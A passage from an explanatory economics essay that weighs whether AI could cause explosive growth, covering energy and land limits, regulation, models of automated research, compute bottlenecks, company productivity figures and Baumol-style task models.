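$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln(1+r)}$$

years, which is 312 years at 3 percent and 35 years at 30 percent.

Waste heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed from space add extra heat. The table shows the estimated warming if all the energy came from sources that add heat. The estimates use the standard law of thermal radiation and ignore greenhouse gases and other feedbacks.

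| Energy use compared with today | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 156 | 18 | 0.7°C |
| 1,000 times | 234 | 26 | 7°C |
| 10,000 times | 312 | 35 | 54°C |

An economy growing at 30 percent a year would thus have about two decades before the heat it produced became a serious problem, unless it relied on solar power or used energy more efficiently. Land could run out in a similar time. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If they expanded in step with output, they would cover all of it after 16 years of 30 percent growth.

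Fast growth makes the exact limits less important. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate in one passage that energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and in another that it could grow ten-thousandfold. At 30 percent annual growth, reaching the higher limit would take only nine years longer.

Nordhaus answers the energy objection by noting that the energy needed for a computation has already fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. Output doesn't have to use energy in fixed proportion, especially if much of that output is information. But present types of chip can't deliver another improvement of that size. *GATE* puts their maximum efficiency at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 3,000 times that of Nvidia's H100, though this estimate is very uncertain. Improvements in computing also don't reduce the minimum energy needed to melt steel.

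Physical limits rule out infinite output but leave room for a period of explosive growth. *GATE* caps computing at 1 percent of the Earth's energy budget. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, chips at maximum efficiency could, within that cap, perform as many operations as about 800,000 brains for every person alive.

### Regulation, slow adoption and unreliable AI

People might also choose to build or use the machines slowly, or not at all. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all work.

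| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33 percent |
| Slow automation | 10–33 percent |
| Unreliable or uncontrollable AI | 10–33 percent |
| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | 10–33 percent |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33 percent |
| Preference for human work | 1–10 percent |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10 percent |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 percent |
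| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10 percent |

Governments could restrict large training runs, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Large data centres are easy to find, which helps regulators for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because AI gets cheaper to train every year and countries would fear falling behind their rivals. They expect the result to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it.

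Their main historical example is Britain's attempt, between the 1780s and the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. The attempt failed because of smuggling. But Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it freely at home, so the episode is weak evidence about whether countries can restrain their own industries.

The argument from competition is stronger. Binder points out that if one country bans the robots, another can build them and collect the profits. World growth could then become explosive even if most countries banned them. If a country with 5 percent of world output doubled its economy every year while the rest grew at 3 percent, world growth would reach about 30 percent after three years. But that country would need enough materials and chips, which others could refuse to sell it.

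Slow automation could spread the gains over so many years that growth never becomes explosive. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years averages only 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 80 years implausible and think the slowest realistic transition would take 30 to 40. Over 40 years the same rise would average 26 percent, which is still below the threshold for explosive growth, so their argument also depends on growth being fastest near the end, as AI takes over the last tasks. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error. That is reasonable if adoption merely starts late, but a transition that takes decades also lowers the peak growth rate.

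Erdil and Besiroglu consider the preference for human work a weaker objection. People still pay to watch human chess players although computers play better, and they may also prefer human teachers and therapists. But even in Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, output rises eightfold. They add that such preferences might hold down measured output without limiting military strength or energy use.

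Unreliable AI could matter more. If a system invents references or can't be trusted to act alone, a person has to check its work, and that person's time limits how much the firm can produce. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could block explosive growth if about a quarter of tasks still needed people and the other tasks were poor substitutes for those that did. Unlike regulation, unreliability wouldn't require international agreement to have this effect, because each firm would have its own reasons to hold back.

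If the nine objections were independent, the midpoints of their ranges would imply only about a one-in-four chance that none of them prevented explosive growth. But Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth about as likely as not, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, since an AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. That seems plausible for shortages of materials or difficult research, but less so for regulation, because more capable AI might give governments more reason to restrict it.

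## Models in which machines do the research

Better technology once led to more people, and so to more researchers, who improved technology further. This loop ended when families in rich countries got smaller. Machines that could do research would restore it, because better technology would again lead to more researchers. Growth would then accelerate as long as the extra researchers more than made up for new ideas getting harder to find.

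### How research produces ideas

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is technology, as before, $R$ is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers), and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ gives the returns to having more researchers at once. If it is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 68 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The other parameter, $\beta$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate of technology:

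$$g_A = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology improves. If $\beta$ is one, the growth rate halves every time technology doubles. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers rises fast enough to cancel this effect, which gives the long-run rate

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R$$

where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If it is one half and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent. Technology that starts out growing faster than this will slow down, because ideas get harder faster than new researchers arrive. If it starts out slower, it speeds up. Growth settles down in this model because better technology has no effect on how fast the number of human researchers grows.

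Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues cite this work as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep progress steady.

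The return to research varies a lot between fields, though. The number of chip researchers grew by about 7 percent a year while chip density doubled every two years, a return of about five. The implied return for the whole economy is about one third.

### Replacing the researchers

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the software. This can improve a lot: Cunningham and colleagues put the fall in the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at 700-fold by 2026. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to $A$, and with $c$ as the constant of proportion, the growth rate becomes

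$$g_A = k\,c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with $B$ equal to $\lambda-\beta$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the return to research is above one. Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both cases, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and the first doubling takes a year.

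| Doubling | Return of 1.5 ($\beta$ = 0.5) | Return of 0.75 ($\beta$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10 months | 14 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Fifth | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 2.5 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 5.2 years | 24.6 years |

With the higher return, the software's efficiency would double infinitely many times within 6.3 years. With the lower return, progress would be very fast but not explosive. Each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the last, but the software would still become a thousand times more efficient within 25 years.

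The handover to machines could also give research a sudden boost if the AI researchers greatly outnumbered the people they replaced. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes such a boost in a model with a fixed stock of computers. In that model, the boost gradually fades if the return is below one, but builds until the software approaches its limits if the return is above one.

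In these models, AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in a 2026 essay that the models therefore represent an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and not the intelligence explosion that Good described. AI systems could also use their research to make themselves more intelligent, so Ord thinks the models may underestimate how fast progress could be.

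### When output pays for more researchers

The threshold of one applies when the number of computers is fixed. Davidson's 2021 study considered the whole economy, where higher output can also pay for more research machines. Machines therefore play the role that population plays in Kremer's model.

To see how much this lowers the threshold, let output be

$$Y = A\,K^{1-u}$$

where $u$ is the share of income that goes to inputs people can't increase by investing. Land is always one of these, and human labour is another for as long as production needs it. A fixed share of the machines does research. By Solow's long-run formula, if technology grows at the rate $g_A$, the stock of machines grows at $g_A/u$, and research effort grows along with it. But keeping technology growing at $g_A$ takes research effort that grows at only $g_A\,\beta/\lambda$. If the economy supplies more research effort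 than this, growth accelerates. The condition is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} > u$$

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked through several such cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If machines do all the production while ideas arrive at a steady rate set outside the model, growth accelerates without end, but output stays finite at every date.

A finite-time singularity can occur if machines do the research. It doesn't require machines to do all of it. If they do a share $f$, and people and machines combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, the condition becomes $f\lambda/\beta > u$. In the notation used here, the thresholds are:

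| What machines do | Return to research needed for a singularity |
|---|---|
| Half of research, while people earn two thirds of income from production | 1.33 |
| All research, while people earn two thirds of income from production | 0.67 |
| All research and all production, with land earning 5 percent of income | 0.05 |

The economy-wide return of about one third meets only the last of these conditions. If that estimate is right, automating research alone would speed up growth for a while but would not make it explosive. Automating production as well makes the condition for explosive growth easy to meet, even though ideas have been getting much harder to find. But these thresholds assume an elasticity of one, and Aghion and colleagues stress that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold growth back.

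### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research on software, chips and other technologies as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips allow more AI systems to work on software, and better software can help engineers design chips. Automating research strengthens this technological feedback. It also strengthens an economic feedback, in which better AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for further research.

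Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson and colleagues use "explosive" to mean superexponential, whether or not growth reaches 30 percent. The exact condition depends on a matrix showing how strongly each technology or stock of equipment affects the growth of every other. Cunningham and colleagues explain that progress accelerates when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than one. This eigenvalue measures the strength of feedback across the whole network when all its parts improve together.

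A small example shows how the feedbacks add up. Let AI research effort be the product of software efficiency, the computing power that each dollar buys, and the amount of money spent on chips. Suppose it grows at some rate $G$. If AI does a share $f_S$ of software research, where the return is $r_S$, software improves at the rate $f_S r_S G$. Hardware improves at $f_H r_H G$ for the same reason. If output rises by $a$ percent for every 1 percent increase in AI labour, spending on chips grows at $aG$. Adding the three together, AI research effort grows faster and faster if

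$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H + a > 1$$

Automating research in several sectors can make progress accelerate even if automating any one of them to the same degree would not. If AI does all software research, with a return of 0.8, progress slows down. If it also does 5 percent of hardware research, where the past return was about five, the total return rises by 0.25 to 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1, and progress accelerates.

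The best-known result in the paper by Davidson and colleagues comes from a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. They assume that AI fully automates software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors. Under these assumptions, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation doesn't predict when that automation will happen.

Six years seems very soon for so little automation outside software. The date is probably so close because software already improves so quickly. As with the curves for world output, the time left until infinity depends only on $B$ and the current growth rate. If efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for AI software, a $B$ of only 0.15 puts infinity six years away. With the same $B$, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would take about 225 years to get there.

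A $B$ of 0.15 is also only slightly above the threshold. If the true value were 0.15 lower, there would be no singularity, and nobody can measure returns to research that precisely. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding, because AI would have to keep taking over the remaining human tasks quickly, including those that are hardest to automate.

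*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies. Its model has a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, and progress feeds on itself when this number is above one. Companies that share their improvements can raise the industry's number above one even if no company would reach that level alone. The number can also pass one before progress visibly accelerates.

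### Research takes time

The equations so far treat research as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped with the next one. A real laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the time one round of this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round takes at least three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite, however large the additions are. For example, if capability grows continuously at a rate proportional to its square, it follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date, but if it grows in rounds of fixed length that each add the square of current capability, its growth is only double exponential.

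A singularity is possible only if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly because their total length grows without limit, but rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, take only about 20 months in total. Once infinitely many rounds fit, the gain from each one hardly matters, because adding the same fixed amount every time is enough to reach infinity.

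The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the series of doublings ends after four years.

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method could take decades, and developing a better way of training models takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these rewrites would probably soon stop producing improvements if the model itself didn't change. Ord therefore thinks it more plausible that progress would accelerate while generations are getting shorter, settle into very fast exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

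In the faster case in the earlier table, the acceleration stops after 4.7 years if each doubling takes one round and no round can take less than three months. Efficiency then rises 16-fold every year. It never becomes infinite, but for quite some time economists would have trouble distinguishing this path from one on which it does. Ord makes a similar point about safety, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

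Davidson and colleagues' equations, which give a singularity in six years, might therefore describe the acceleration well for several years and then fail before the singular date. Ord adds that even a continuous model has no singular date if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. Capability then grows as a double exponential, like the one Kurzweil fitted to computing power.

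### Too many researchers and too few experiments

Fast exponential growth would still require AI researchers to be useful in enormous numbers. In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) questions whether they would be. A factory owner who doubles every input can build a second, identical factory and produce at least twice as much. Doubling every input to research may not double its useful output, because two teams might make the same discovery and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing.

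The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for some of this waste, but perhaps not enough. With $\lambda$ at one half, a million times as many researchers still make progress a thousand times as fast. But if a tenth of the work on a project had to happen in sequence, an unlimited number of researchers could finish it at most ten times as fast. Trammell argues that models of technology have lacked a parameter for how well people can divide, coordinate and recombine research. Unlike extra copies, machines that think faster could shorten the sequential steps, so this limit might delay a singularity without ruling it out.

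AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of its models. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of computers, most of the new researchers might have to wait for computing time.

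Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates how much this could matter. With researchers $R$ and computing power for experiments $E$ both set to one today, and with equal weights, the standard formula for the pace of progress is

$$\text{pace} = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}R^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where the elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is negative, the elasticity is below one, and the term for researchers vanishes as their number grows. The pace then approaches $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

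| Value of $\rho$ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible pace (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Forethought uses the first value and calculates that research could speed up by a factor of about 30 at most. That would eventually end the acceleration, but only after research became fast enough to make a decade of progress in four months. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited superhuman researchers would only double the pace. Either limit would rise as the world's stock of AI chips grows, and that stock has been growing more than threefold a year. Researchers have tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in wages and the price of computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

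Computing power may also limit the gains from better software. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements to AI software help large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone builds a computer large enough to exploit it, and software research would stall if computers stopped growing. But researchers may have chosen to develop algorithms for large computers because they expected to have them.

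AI might also be much better at some research tasks than others. Suppose training a model has two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements, which suggests that early gains may be a poor guide to later ones.

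### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback inside AI companies by multiplying three numbers: the return to research, the percentage by which better AI increases research effort, and the amount by which more efficient software improves AI. If the product is above one, AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return to research of one. They measure AI capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate from past models that each unit increase in the natural log of efficiency adds about 6.5 points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Each extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

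Cunningham and colleagues derive the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening.

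The survey answer is probably too high, as they point out, and people's productivity is only one part of research effort. Both considerations support their conclusion. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than the early ones did. The survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points don't quite match the survey answer.

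The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, and the choice between them could reverse the conclusion. Here the other numbers stay the same:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 percent |
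| 10-fold | 7 percent |

The tenfold estimate would put the threshold below the 9 percent gain. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version, two of the paper's co-authors described the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another method in the paper gives less support for acceleration. It estimates the gain in research effort per index point by multiplying AI's share of research spending by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which reflects the extent to which better AI can replace a larger quantity of AI. Even at 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running AI systems to reach the threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, and the range comes from a 2023 study of much older models.

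Ord doubts that any measurement of today's feedback strength could settle whether a singularity will follow. The strength could later rise above one or fall below it, so its current value is only limited evidence.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Most of the evidence on how much research AI already does comes from companies that sell AI, and all the figures in this table are self-reported.

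| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | From under 5 percent before Claude Code's preview release to 80 percent in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude did better than staff | From 50 percent for 2025 models to 64 percent in April 2026 |
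| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run coding agents | Up 100-fold in about six months, as of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

The code-writing figure comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The spending figures come from an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog. Cunningham and colleagues report the other figures.

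These numbers mostly measure activity. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, especially if AI writes longer programs than people do. The 100-fold rise started from a small base. Spending is somewhat more informative, because a company wouldn't knowingly pay $600 a day per researcher for nothing. That $600 would buy four hours of skilled human work at $150 an hour.

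Results from outside Anthropic are weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. They also cite an earlier METR study in which AI made experienced programmers slower.

METR also tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1 percent improvement took a person roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the contest's best ideas were already in use by then. But a self-sustaining acceleration would also require AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones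 were gone.

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research might have little effect on the wider economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise output. AI learns most easily from tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster, and such tasks also feed back into AI research. Software could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while AI remained mediocre at nursing or managing a building site. An intelligence explosion would then show up first in test scores and computing costs, and economic growth might stay near 2 percent for some time afterwards.

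## Models in which the slowest tasks limit growth

Growth in total output might not accelerate even if AI software improved at an accelerating rate. Most products take many kinds of work, and as some kinds become cheap, the ones that stay expensive account for more of the cost and hold back further growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to this argument.

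### Information and handicrafts

The economist William Baumol made the argument in the 1960s, using live music as his example. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players and about half an hour, as it did in Beethoven's lifetime, while factories need less and less labour per item. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

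The consequences for growth depend on how buyers respond. In Nordhaus's economy of information and handicrafts, only information gets cheaper. If $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods and $h$ is the yearly fall in the relative price of information, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts grows at the rate

$$(\sigma - 1)\,h$$

National accounts weight each good by how much people spend on it, so progress in information raises overall growth by $h$ times information's share of spending. The table starts with equal spending on both goods and a price that falls by 10 percent a year.

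| Years from now | Information's share, elasticity 0.5 | Overall growth | Information's share, elasticity 1.5 | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 5 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 | 27 percent | 2.7 percent | 73 percent | 7.3 percent |
| 50 | 8 percent | 0.8 percent | 92 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 100 | 1 percent | 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 9.9 percent |

When the elasticity is below one, handicrafts come to dominate spending and growth fades, even though information keeps improving as fast as before. People keep using more information, but its price falls faster than their use rises, so it takes up a smaller share of their spending. When the elasticity is above one, information comes to dominate spending and growth approaches 10 percent. When it is exactly one, the shares never change and growth stays at 5 percent. Nordhaus also looked for this effect in US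 industry data.

### From goods to tasks

Aghion and colleagues applied Baumol's idea to production tasks. They concluded that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A car factory that could weld and paint for free would still need someone to negotiate with suppliers and fix the machines.

Automation does two things in such an economy. It spreads the existing machines over more tasks, and it lets workers concentrate on the tasks that are left. The second effect matters more for growth when human tasks are the scarce ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work through a simple case in which people are equally good at every task. There, the effective productivity of labour grows because of automation at the rate

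$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks every year, productivity grows by 2 percent a year.

In these models, steady automation produces steady growth. This could explain why electricity, engines and computers replaced so much human work without making growth accelerate. It also fits the fairly stable division of income between workers and owners of capital. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, but improving the machines makes the tasks they already do cheaper, which lowers it. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in a 2024 paper, which Jones and Tonetti build on, that these two effects can balance even when automation is far from complete.

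### What unlimited software would be worth

A simple rule gives the gain from making one task free. Suppose output $Y$ depends on tasks $Y_1, Y_2$ and so on through

$$Y^{-\gamma} = a_1Y_1^{-\gamma} + a_2Y_2^{-\gamma} + \dots, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

where the $a$'s reflect how important each task is. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total equals that task's share of income, $s$. With an elasticity below one, $\gamma$ is positive, so if machines supply an unlimited amount of one task, its term falls to zero. The other terms remain, and together they make up $1-s$ of the old total. Solving for output gives

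$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity is one half, the exponent is one, and unlimited software raises output by 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. The rule that a free task adds about its own share of GDP is only right near that elasticity, though, and the answer changes a lot elsewhere:

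| Share of income going to the tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The figures show output as a multiple of its old level. Jones and Tonetti use the second row to represent unlimited AI that does all cognitive work. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if the elasticity is 0.2.

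These gains are very small for such an extreme change, partly because the rule holds everything else fixed. Displaced cognitive workers would look for other jobs. If they were half the workforce, and all of them moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain in the second row at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48 percent instead of 19, even without extra machines. Erdil and Besiroglu's pessimistic case, in which output rises eightfold, includes this kind of movement. Without it, output would only double under their assumptions.

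The 2 percent in the software example covers only the tasks that software does today. Software that could also do an accountant's work would be taking over a task that people now do, so that case belongs in the second row.

### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used a related rule for smaller improvements. When a task gets a little cheaper, total productivity rises by the task's share of costs times the percentage saved, whatever the elasticity is.

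He started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks. He then assumed that automating a little under a quarter of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves about 5 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 15 percent. Multiplying 5 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon disputed some of these choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year.

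The 5 percent figure is out of date. The 20 percent came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, and the share that would be profitable came from a study of what it cost to automate visual tasks. Since then, METR's time horizon has risen from a few minutes to at least 16 hours. AI has also become much cheaper. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (Taylor 2026) reprints the abstract of a study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which found that "the price of intelligence" had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Many tasks that were too expensive to automate may now be worth automating, at least where the machine's work doesn't need much checking.

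Multiplying the share of tasks affected by the cost savings on those tasks is still a useful way to estimate AI's effect on productivity. If AI cut costs by 30 percent on 30 percent of tasks over ten years, it would add about 0.9 points a year to productivity growth. That increase would be large by historical standards but far short of explosive growth.

### Measuring past automation

Acemoglu's method takes the amount of automation as given. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation occurred in the past and built a model in which automation leads to more automation. They published several versions in 2026, and the numbers below come from the March version unless stated otherwise.

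In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving while people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer, and answer, "Probably not much better".

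They split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

$$g_A = b + s_K\,(m - p)$$

Here $m$ is how fast machines improve at the tasks they do, $p$ is how fast people improve at theirs, and $s_K$ is the capital share. The baseline $b$ combines $p$ with any productivity growth from other sources. The speed gap, $m - p$, is how much faster machines improve than people. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was −0.1 percent a year, the capital share averaged 35 percent, and the speed gap was 3.6 percentage points. Together these account for nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in productivity.

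The hard part was finding out how many tasks machines had taken over. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and to judge how far each one was automated in different years. For private business, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They call this step a "heroic measurement", and the results depend on it heavily:

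| Sector | Speed gap (points a year) | Speed gap if automation was half as fast | Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 | 0.1 | 87 percent |
| Agriculture | 3.2 | 0.7 | 28 percent |
| Computers | 9.5 | 2.0 | 20 percent |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 | 1.4 | 57 percent |
| Retail | 8.5 | 2.2 | 50 percent |
| Software | 3.8 | −1.0 | 50 percent |

The last column shows what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950 (or 1987 for the last four sectors). In private business, the automated tasks would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero, and the improving machines would have added very little to growth.

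The third column is more worrying because the speed gap in private business almost disappears if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two. The gaps are meant as minimum values, but that holds only if the automation rates are right and firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The findings have also changed between versions. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the speed gap at 5 points or more. In a February talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attributed about half of past growth to automation.

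### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, and new ideas make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Tasks vary in how hard they are to automate, and they set the spread of difficulties so that the model reproduces the automation and capital shares observed since 1950.

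They ran the model at two speeds. In one, machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. In the other, they improve at the pace of the computer industry, a case that Jones labels "Moore's Law Everywhere". The most recent figures available are from a talk he gave in May 2026:

| Pace of improvement | Year | Growth in income per person | Income compared with steady 2 percent growth |
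|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 2040 | 2.3 percent | 4 percent higher |
| Private business | 2060 | 2.6 percent | 15 percent higher |
| Private business | 2080 | 3.0 percent | 38 percent higher |
| Computers | 2030 | 7.3 percent | 1.5 times |
| Computers | 2040 | 13.0 percent | 3.2 times |

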